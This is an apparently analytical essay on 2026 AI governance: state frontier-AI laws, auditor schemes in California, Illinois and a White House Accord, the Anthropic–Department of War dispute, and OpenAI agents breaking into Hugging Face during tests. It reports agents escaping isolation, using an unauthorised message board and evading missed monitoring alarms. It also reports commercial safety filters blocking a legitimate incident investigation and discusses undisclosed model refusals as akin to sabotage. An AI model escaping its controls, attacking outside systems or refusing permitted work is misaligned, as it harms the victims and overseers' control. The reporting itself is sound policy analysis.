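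Comparing states with and without a law is a poor way to learn whether the law prevents AI catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare. Identity theft happens often enough for such a comparison, but a state could have no rules on biological weapons for ten years and avoid a disaster by luck. States can still learn which reporting forms produce useful information, how many incidents developers disclose, and whether a small state office can understand the reports.

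The best-known estimate of cost is from CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, who calculated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster and becoming more productive. If federal taxes take roughly 17% of national income, as they have in recent years, this revenue implies about $3.3 trillion of extra income over the period. If preemption sped up adoption by only half as much as Wagener assumes, the extra revenue would presumably fall by about half.

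CCIA's $600 billion estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it does not measure what the FRONTIER Act would save. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, but section 9(b) would affect only a few laws on a few subjects. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate also rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

No one seems to have independently measured what frontier developers spend on complying with different state laws. The extra cost of incident reports is probably small, because a developer that can meet New York's 72-hour deadline can send California the same facts on the same day, even if it has to fill in a second form. Complying is harder when one state requires data that another forbids a company to keep. Such conflicts are more likely in laws about children, privacy and the everyday use of AI, most of which the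 FRONTIER Act would leave to the states.

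## External auditors in California, Illinois and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire outside bodies to assess their safety measures, and Illinois already has a law that will require annual audits. Both rely on a private body between the developer and the state. Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and a developer that checks itself has a reason to judge itself leniently. An external auditor can supply the missing expertise, but it can also end up serving the interests of the developer that pays it.

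### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private organisations to regulate AI. The government would set the result it wants and leave the methods to the private regulators. For self-driving cars, it could set a maximum accident rate and require regulators seeking a licence to show that their rules could keep clients below it. Every car company would have to choose a licensed regulator, buy its oversight, follow its rules and accept its penalties, but could switch to another. If a regulator's clients had too many accidents, the government could take away its licence.

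An ordinary auditor checks whether a company follows rules that somebody else wrote, and reports what it finds. A private regulator in this scheme would write and enforce the rules itself, which would make it a centre of authority. The government would have a coordinating role.

Competition could improve oversight because private regulators would have to win clients. One might work out how to check a developer's records automatically, while its rival still made engineers fill in forms. If both achieved the required result, developers would move to the cheaper one and the public would be just as safe. Private regulators could also pay salaries closer to what developers pay.

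But a developer might simply prefer the regulator that finds the fewest faults. Whether leniency pays depends on how likely the government is to notice it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient regulator attracts an extra $10 million a year in business, and that losing its licence would cost it $100 million in future profits. If *q* is the chance of losing the licence in a given year, leniency pays when

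10 > 100 × *q*

or when *q* is below 10%. With cars, accidents happen every day, so the government would soon notice a bad regulator. An AI catastrophe might happen only once in 50 years even under lenient regulation. If the government learned about leniency only from catastrophes, *q* would be about 2%, and the lenient regulator would come out ahead. The government would therefore have to measure something more frequent, such as how often each regulator misses faults that inspectors have planted.

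Credit ratings offer some evidence on the effects of competition. Since the 1970s, most companies that issue bonds have paid agencies to rate them. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings and became worse at predicting which companies would default. Han Xia (2014) found the opposite effect when the new competitor was Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. Standard & Poor's ratings became more informative for the companies that Egan-Jones began to cover. Competition seems to help when the new competitor is paid by someone other than the companies it rates, but Hadfield and Clark would have developers pay all of the competitors.

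Credit ratings were only a partial test of their proposal, however. American regulators registered the agencies, but a 2006 law barred the regulators from regulating the substance of the ratings. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. A government that checked the agencies' results every year might have acted sooner.

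### California's voluntary auditors

California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, started out fairly close to a regulatory market. Its first version would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the reward for it as civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. By May 2025 lawmakers had reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

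Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that lawmakers then dropped the presumption and put a new state commission in charge of approving auditors. They later replaced the commission with the existing Government Operations Agency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

Suppose a certified medical model gives advice that injures a patient, who sues the developer. Under the first version, the developer would have been immune. Under the second, the patient could have won by proving the developer was careless. Under the enacted law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, a court may consider an audit, but the audit does not decide the case.

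This change protects injured people, and it removes a strong reason to shop for a lenient certifier. It also removes the main reason to get an audit, since the law does not require one. Developers may still want an audit if insurers or large customers ask for it.

The law creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to choose them, and it must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology, but they will help set the standards for people who may audit their employers.

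A developer may pay an approved auditor at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. When choosing auditors, the agency must consider whether they are free of the developer's control. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an auditor for reasons such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. But the law gives auditors no right of access, so what they can see depends on their contract with the developer. The law also does not require the developer to publish a bad report or fix the faults found.

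The auditors must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any funding changes that affect their independence. Their first reports are not due until a year after approval. If the agency takes all the time it is allowed, the first will not arrive until 2029.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's companion bill, AB 1405, became law on the same day. CIO Dive describes it as a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Under the original plan for the two bills, the commission would have published minimum standards for obeying state law and more advanced ones for safety, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the enacted SB 813, the state instead mainly sets criteria for the auditors, who propose their own tests when they apply.

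The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source, which in Sacramento usually means the group that asked for it. Omidyar Network (2026), the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, supported both SB 813 and AB 1405. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. The final text of SB 813 did not require anyone to undergo an audit, which made it easier to agree on. Resistance had largely disappeared by the end, and the state senate approved the bill by 37 votes to 0.

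### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The state senate passed it 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every frontier-model developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor each year from 1 January 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can presumably hire a different one the following year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including access to people who understand the safety of frontier models,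 but no state office has to approve the choice.

The auditor's right of access is much stronger than in California. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published safety documents. It may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. These limits help keep dangerous information secret but make the auditor's work harder to check later.

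The audit checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for its safety plan, known as a frontier AI framework, and whether it has followed that plan. The law lists the subjects the plan must cover but lets the developer decide most of what it promises.

Suppose a developer called Delta promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons before releasing it, and the auditor discovers that Delta released one model without the test. The auditor must describe the lapse, explain why it happened and recommend any changes that would prevent another. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Delta must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If Delta had promised only "appropriate" tests, the auditor might have had no lapse to report.

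The attorney general could sue Delta over the lapse. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company just above the law's revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so a first penalty would cost it less than a day's revenue, though bad publicity might cost it more. Neither the auditor nor the state could withdraw the untested model, which might have been in use for most of a year before the audit found the problem.

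The law gives state officials access to the report on request, but they may not see all of it because the developer can redact trade secrets and information that affects security. Delta would have to explain its redactions as far as it safely could, and keep the full version for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years after that.

Illinois also lets developers comply by following a federal law or guidance document that requires equivalent audits and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act might have qualified, though its July version would have displaced Illinois's audit rules anyway. The White House Accord would not qualify as it stands because it doesn't require incident reports.

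### The White House Accord

Donald Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the Accord's four "layers of controls and audits".

The company first sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. These controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls separately. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone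 involved and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

These layers can catch different mistakes. Suppose a model reaches the internet during a supposedly isolated test. The monitoring system should raise an alarm. If it doesn't, the internal team might notice the failure in a drill. If the team has never run a drill, the auditor could report that, and the committee could order one. But a chief executive who wanted to ignore the problem would have influence over all four. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, controls most of the votes at Meta, so even the independent directors on its committee need his support to keep their seats.

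The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may make sense "over time", and agreed to meet regularly in the meantime to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company could therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on an easy test.

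Even the meetings carry some legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A standard that six rivals agree on in private could protect the public but could also keep out smaller competitors.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

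On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Crowell & Moring report that the other senior figures include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of War. The Force is to consult companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

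The Force is also considering how existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts. It does not seem to have the power to order developers to do anything, but some of its members have legal powers in their other jobs that might help enforce the Accord indirectly. The FTC, for example, has long taken action against companies that break their published privacy promises, and it is already investigating several AI companies. If a developer advertised that it was following the Accord without ever hiring an auditor, the FTC might be able to sue. But Ferguson would then be deciding whether to bring a lawsuit that could embarrass a scheme his own task force helps run.

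The Force also has two jobs that can conflict, because Trump set it up to make sure America "continues to lead the World" in AI. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics said it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs between different agencies.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. The White House afterwards published the dates, which Reuters reported.

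| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for introducing them | Have minimum standards in place |
| Internal team | Form the team | – |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | – |
| Board committee | – | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to judge, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has named an auditor. But a company could meet every deadline with a small team, an inexperienced auditor and one short committee meeting. Companies will also hire their auditors before the deadline for having minimum standards in place, so the first auditors may have to help write the standards they later apply, and may then be reluctant to call those standards inadequate.

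Still, auditors should start work under the Accord at least a year before they do under Illinois's law. If they find serious faults in 2027, lawmakers could use that experience to improve the compulsory audits, provided that the companies publish the results, which the Accord does not require.

### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit can easily miss a problem that begins and ends between visits. In an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, and committed Anthropic to admitting them whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

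An evaluator inside the company could watch a training run, question the engineers and warn of problems before a release. This would make development easier to monitor but would do less to give anyone the power to stop it. Unless the terms say otherwise, the developer could ignore the evaluator's warning or end the arrangement.

Neither company seems to have disclosed who its evaluators will be, what they will be allowed to see or whether they have started. The Accord may speed things up, because the same organisation could serve as both the external auditor due by the end of December and an embedded evaluator. Combining the jobs would be cheaper, but an auditor that shared an office with the engineers all year might find it harder to write a damning report about them.

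On-site examiners do not always prevent large losses. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office, even though about 65 federal examiners were working full-time inside the bank. The bank could not dismiss these examiners, who were government officials. An embedded evaluator at an AI company will probably have less legal protection, and will have to understand systems that even the developer's own engineers sometimes misunderstand.

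### Voluntary promises and legal duties

| Question | California | Illinois | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer have an audit? | No | Yes, every year from 2028 if it is large | It has promised to, but no law requires it |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| May the fee depend on the result? | Not for an approved auditor | No | The Accord does not say |
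| Who approves the auditor? | The Government Operations Agency | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can dismiss it? | The developer; the agency can also withdraw approval | The developer | The developer |
| What may it see? | Whatever the contract allows | Everything reasonably necessary | Whatever the company allows |
| What follows a bad report? | The law requires nothing | Publication, and a possible lawsuit by the attorney general | The board committee should see that the company fixes the fault |

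The two state laws handle auditor independence better than the Accord, which asks for an "independent" auditor without defining the word. Of the three, only California has a public body that can act against a bad auditor. Illinois has the strongest consequences for developers, because a developer that ignores the requirement breaks the law. The Accord is better only on timing and on its attention to the board, whose directors could stop a release.

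The two state laws could also make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Illinois requires developers to hire a competent auditor but has no list of competent auditors, and California is about to create one. A developer could hire a California-approved auditor for its Illinois audit, and California could then withdraw its approval if the auditor did the work badly. The Ostroms would probably have liked this division of work, but it succeeds only if developers choose to use the list, and a developer that wanted a lenient auditor could look elsewhere.

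None of the three lets the auditor block a release. The private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's proposal could do so if the government's licence allowed it. California's first draft would have given certifiers a weaker power, to withdraw a model's certificate and with it the developer's protection in court.

### What happened to auditors elsewhere

Listed companies have long paid their own auditors, sometimes with terrible results. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its books and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. An honest audit would have put more than $50 million a year in fees at risk. Bans on fees that depend on the audit's result, like those in California and Illinois, would not have solved this problem, because Andersen had reason to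 approve the accounts just to keep Enron as a client, even without a bonus for a clean report.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It took the power to hire and dismiss the auditor away from managers and gave it to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work.

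Inspection seems to have improved audits. Some countries refused to let the American board inspect their audit firms, which allowed Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) to compare foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, he found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to report weak financial controls and to warn that a client might fail. Even so, in 2023 the board's inspectors found that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors concentrate on risky ones.

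An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more radical reform. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues changed this system for about half of 473 plants, as they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

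Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most. But the result suggests that auditors misreported more because of how factories chose and paid them than because they lacked skill.

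AI audits will be harder to fix this way. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the smoke again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is safe. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors with no ties to the developer, and few organisations have the skills. An auditor that specialises in frontier models will also have very few clients. British rules generally stop a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of its fees. If an AI auditor worked only for the six companies that signed the Accord, at least one of them would provide a sixth or more of its fees, or about 17%.

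Illinois could still create a central fund by collecting fees from developers, then choose the auditor itself and pay a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. The developer would pay the same amount but could no longer reward a friendly auditor with another year's work.

Illinois could also borrow a less demanding rule from accounting. When an American listed company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent serious disagreements with the former auditor. SB 315's audit provisions contain nothing similar. A developer could change auditors after a critical report without announcing it, and the public would have to compare the signatures on that report and the next year's to notice.

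## Anthropic against the US Department of War

In early 2026 a developer tried to limit what a government does, whereas state laws, audits and the White House Accord all try to limit developers. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for anything the law allowed. Anthropic refused two uses, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal work and from every military contractor. Two courts have since disagreed about how much of that response was legal.

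### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision. The department did not treat these bans as a security problem at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of checks.

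That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted a new clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

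Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each refusal. He thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was mainly about who had the right to decide.

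### Four days in February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy was there, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put national defence orders first. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

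Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the department six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth then ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

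The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### What rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the contract allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. However, the weapons clause OpenAI published applied only where the law or the department's policy required human control. The department could therefore relax the limit by changing its policy, which Anthropic's flat ban would not have allowed.

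In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. Any other developer that signed a new contract after 9 January presumably accepted the same general clause, but developers have published too little of their contracts to show what exceptions they obtained. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

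### What the designation does

The department issued designations under two laws. Section 3252 lets it exclude a supplier from its national security systems, such as those that run weapons or handle intelligence, if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes the second designation as broader. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review that designation, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March.

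Both designations bar Anthropic as a subcontractor as well as a direct supplier. For example, a company that builds logistics software for the army may not put Claude in it, but may still use Claude to build an online shop. Hegseth's announcement of 27 February would have banned both uses. The government later conceded that no statute allowed the wider ban.

| Measure | What it ordered or threatened | Position in late November 2026 |
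|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology | The California court ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's directive | No military contractor may do any business with Anthropic | Struck down |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic may not supply the department's national security systems | Struck down |
| Section 4713 designation | Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department | Upheld, but Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
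| Defense Production Act | The government might force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | Never used |

### What the courts decided

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech. Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government's lawyers replied that the department would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the department had accepted the two limits for about two years without complaint.

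Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to answer first. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The department also skipped required steps. It never explained why milder measures would not work, and it took its risk assessment from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although its regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's directive exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not made a clear enough case.

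The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". He found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

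The two courts considered different ways of controlling a model. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter Claude or shut it down once the department has installed it. Katsas worried about how Anthropic trains the model before delivering it. In 2025, for instance, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked to fix the problem. The department tests each version before using it, which should reveal many such refusals, but no test can cover every situation in a war. Katsas's worry is therefore reasonable, but it applies to any developer's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than its rivals.

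The judges also read the law differently. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read the words "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713 to cover a supplier's actions, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop foreign sabotage, and that the ruling left a contractor to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

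On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court does not seem to have decided yet. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

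The judges have been ruling on speech, fair procedure and the meaning of two statutes. Neither court had to decide whether a developer should be able to set limits on a state's use of AI, or whether the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits. Lin stressed that the department may choose another supplier, and neither ruling requires it to keep using Claude.

### How much of a veto did Anthropic have?

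Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In practice the department decides how to use an installed copy of Claude, and Congress or a court can overrule it. Anthropic cannot see what soldiers ask the model, so it would learn of a breach only if the department, a contractor or a journalist revealed it. The company could not stop the use in time, but it could complain, sue or refuse to supply the next version. The department answers to the president, Congress and the courts, while Amodei answers mainly to Anthropic's board and investors.

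The charge is stronger if Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025 is right. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. A commander with three minutes to respond to incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to approve an exception. But the department would have known about the ban in advance and could have used a different system for missile defence.

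Training could give Anthropic much more control than its contract did. A model that has learned to refuse a task will refuse it even on a classified network that no Anthropic employee can reach. If the developer discloses such refusals, the department can test for them and buy a different product. An undisclosed refusal would come close to the sabotage that both statutes were written to prevent.

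### The case for the government

Trump and Hegseth argued that military decisions belong to an elected commander-in-chief and the officials he appoints. Voters who dislike how a president uses the army can punish his party, as they did in November 2026, but they cannot remove Amodei. This argument does not depend on trusting Trump, because if suppliers may set policy, citizens have to hope that the suppliers share their values. Someone who welcomes Anthropic's limits might be appalled by a developer that refused to let its model help defend Taiwan, or that allowed surveillance of one political party's supporters and not the other's.

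The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. If one of a hundred boot makers refuses to supply the army, the army can buy from the others. If all five or six leading AI developers adopted the same ban, they would in effect be writing a law for the armed forces without a vote in Congress. Hobbes, who thought corporations held only the powers the sovereign gave them, would have seen the developers as a second sovereign inside the state.

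An army also needs equipment that works when needed. Unlike a rifle, a model trained on its developer's principles may have something like opinions about its target. The department may sensibly prefer a slightly worse model to one that might refuse an order.

These arguments justify buying from another company, which Anthropic never disputed. They justify forcing a company to comply only if the state cannot get what it needs elsewhere, and OpenAI's deal suggests that it could. If one developer moved far ahead of the others, its refusal would determine what the country's military could do. Congress would then have a much stronger case for requiring that company to serve, with conditions and compensation set out in law.

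### The case for a right to refuse

Private companies have refused governments before. In 2016 Pfizer restricted sales of its drugs to stop American prisons from using them in executions. Elected legislatures had approved the death penalty, and Pfizer and other drug makers made it harder to carry out by refusing to supply the drugs. Some states found new suppliers, and others changed their method of execution. Pfizer controlled only its own products, so few people would say it had taken over the criminal law.

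A seller may also know more than the buyer about what its product cannot do. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons largely because of the limits of current models, and his judgement could change as models improve. But the department has its own testers and knows much more than Anthropic about weapons, so it could reasonably say that it could judge the risk itself.

The objection to surveillance is different, because Claude might do it well. American agencies can already buy some records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. Few agencies had the staff to study such records for the whole population, but an AI model could combine them with other data into a profile of almost every adult. This might well be lawful, although Congress never decided to allow it. The clause would also let the department's own lawyers make the initial judgement of what is lawful, sometimes for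 secret programmes.

Congress, rather than Amodei, should update the law. But that can take years, and one supplier's refusal does not stop Congress from acting. If Congress explicitly authorised mass surveillance, Anthropic could no longer argue that the law had merely fallen behind. It could still decline to sell, but only on grounds of conscience.

The strongest argument for Anthropic concerns the government's response to its refusal. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they all took effect, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, or at least 20 times as much. The designation that survives should cost it far less because it covers only work for the department. But every other developer has seen what a refusal might cost. If a company can refuse only until the government objects, it does not hold independent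 authority, and a polycentric system cannot rely on it to check the state.

### Kuyper and the sword

Kuyper would probably have sided with the department on autonomous weapons, at least once officials had heard Anthropic's warning that the technology was unreliable. Sphere sovereignty requires the state to respect the authority of business, but Kuyper gave armed force to the government alone. Deciding how an army fights is therefore the state's own work, and a company that tried to control it would be exceeding its authority.

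Mass surveillance is harder for the department to defend. A government that watches every household, congregation and newsroom is acting well outside its own sphere, even if it says it is looking for enemies. Kuyper would have shared Anthropic's alarm. But he expected parliament and the law to protect citizens from the state, and he might have been uneasy about relying on an AI company's terms of service to do it.

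He also defended freedom of conscience, which could protect an engineer who refuses to build a weapon. It is less clear that a corporation has a conscience. Catholic theologians nevertheless told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic's position fits Catholic teaching, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

Kuyper would have had the least sympathy for Hegseth's order to the contractors. The government can choose the army's software, but it has no business deciding whether an aircraft manufacturer uses Claude to answer its civilian customers. In giving that order, the state left its own sphere to punish Anthropic for what it had said and refused to do within the company's.

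## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into an Australian government website. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching the web or running code, with little human supervision. The agents were trying to complete tests that OpenAI had set them, and nobody at the company had told them to attack anyone. No single office was in charge of the response. Two research groups, American officials, the Australian parliament, OpenAI and the victims each did part of the work, often without a clear legal duty to do so.

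### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to a test of the agents' hacking skills and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service, responders found that agents had also taken control of it. The responders shut the service down and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

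The people who handled the July alarm did not know about the message board, although their colleagues had seen it nearly six weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about one flaw on 6 July, but it does not seem to have told any outside body what its agents were doing, so only OpenAI could have intervened before they attacked somebody else.

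### From the break-in to OpenAI's admission

The agents were inside parts of Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. The company detected them with its own monitoring and removed them. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible or who was running it.

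Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the companies' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. If a central regulator had allowed only the commercial models, Hugging Face might have had no suitable tool.

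On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an internal alarm led OpenAI staff to the agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies compared their evidence and connected the cases that day.

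The alarm came from activity inside OpenAI's own network, so Hugging Face's announcement probably did not lead to this discovery. But Hugging Face's evidence made the connection quick to confirm and hard to deny. Because the public already knew about the attack, OpenAI also could not easily have hidden its role.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Under what duty or power | What they needed from OpenAI |
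|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected and removed the agents | It was protecting its own systems | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public and law enforcement | No clear duty | Nothing, but it could not name the attacker |
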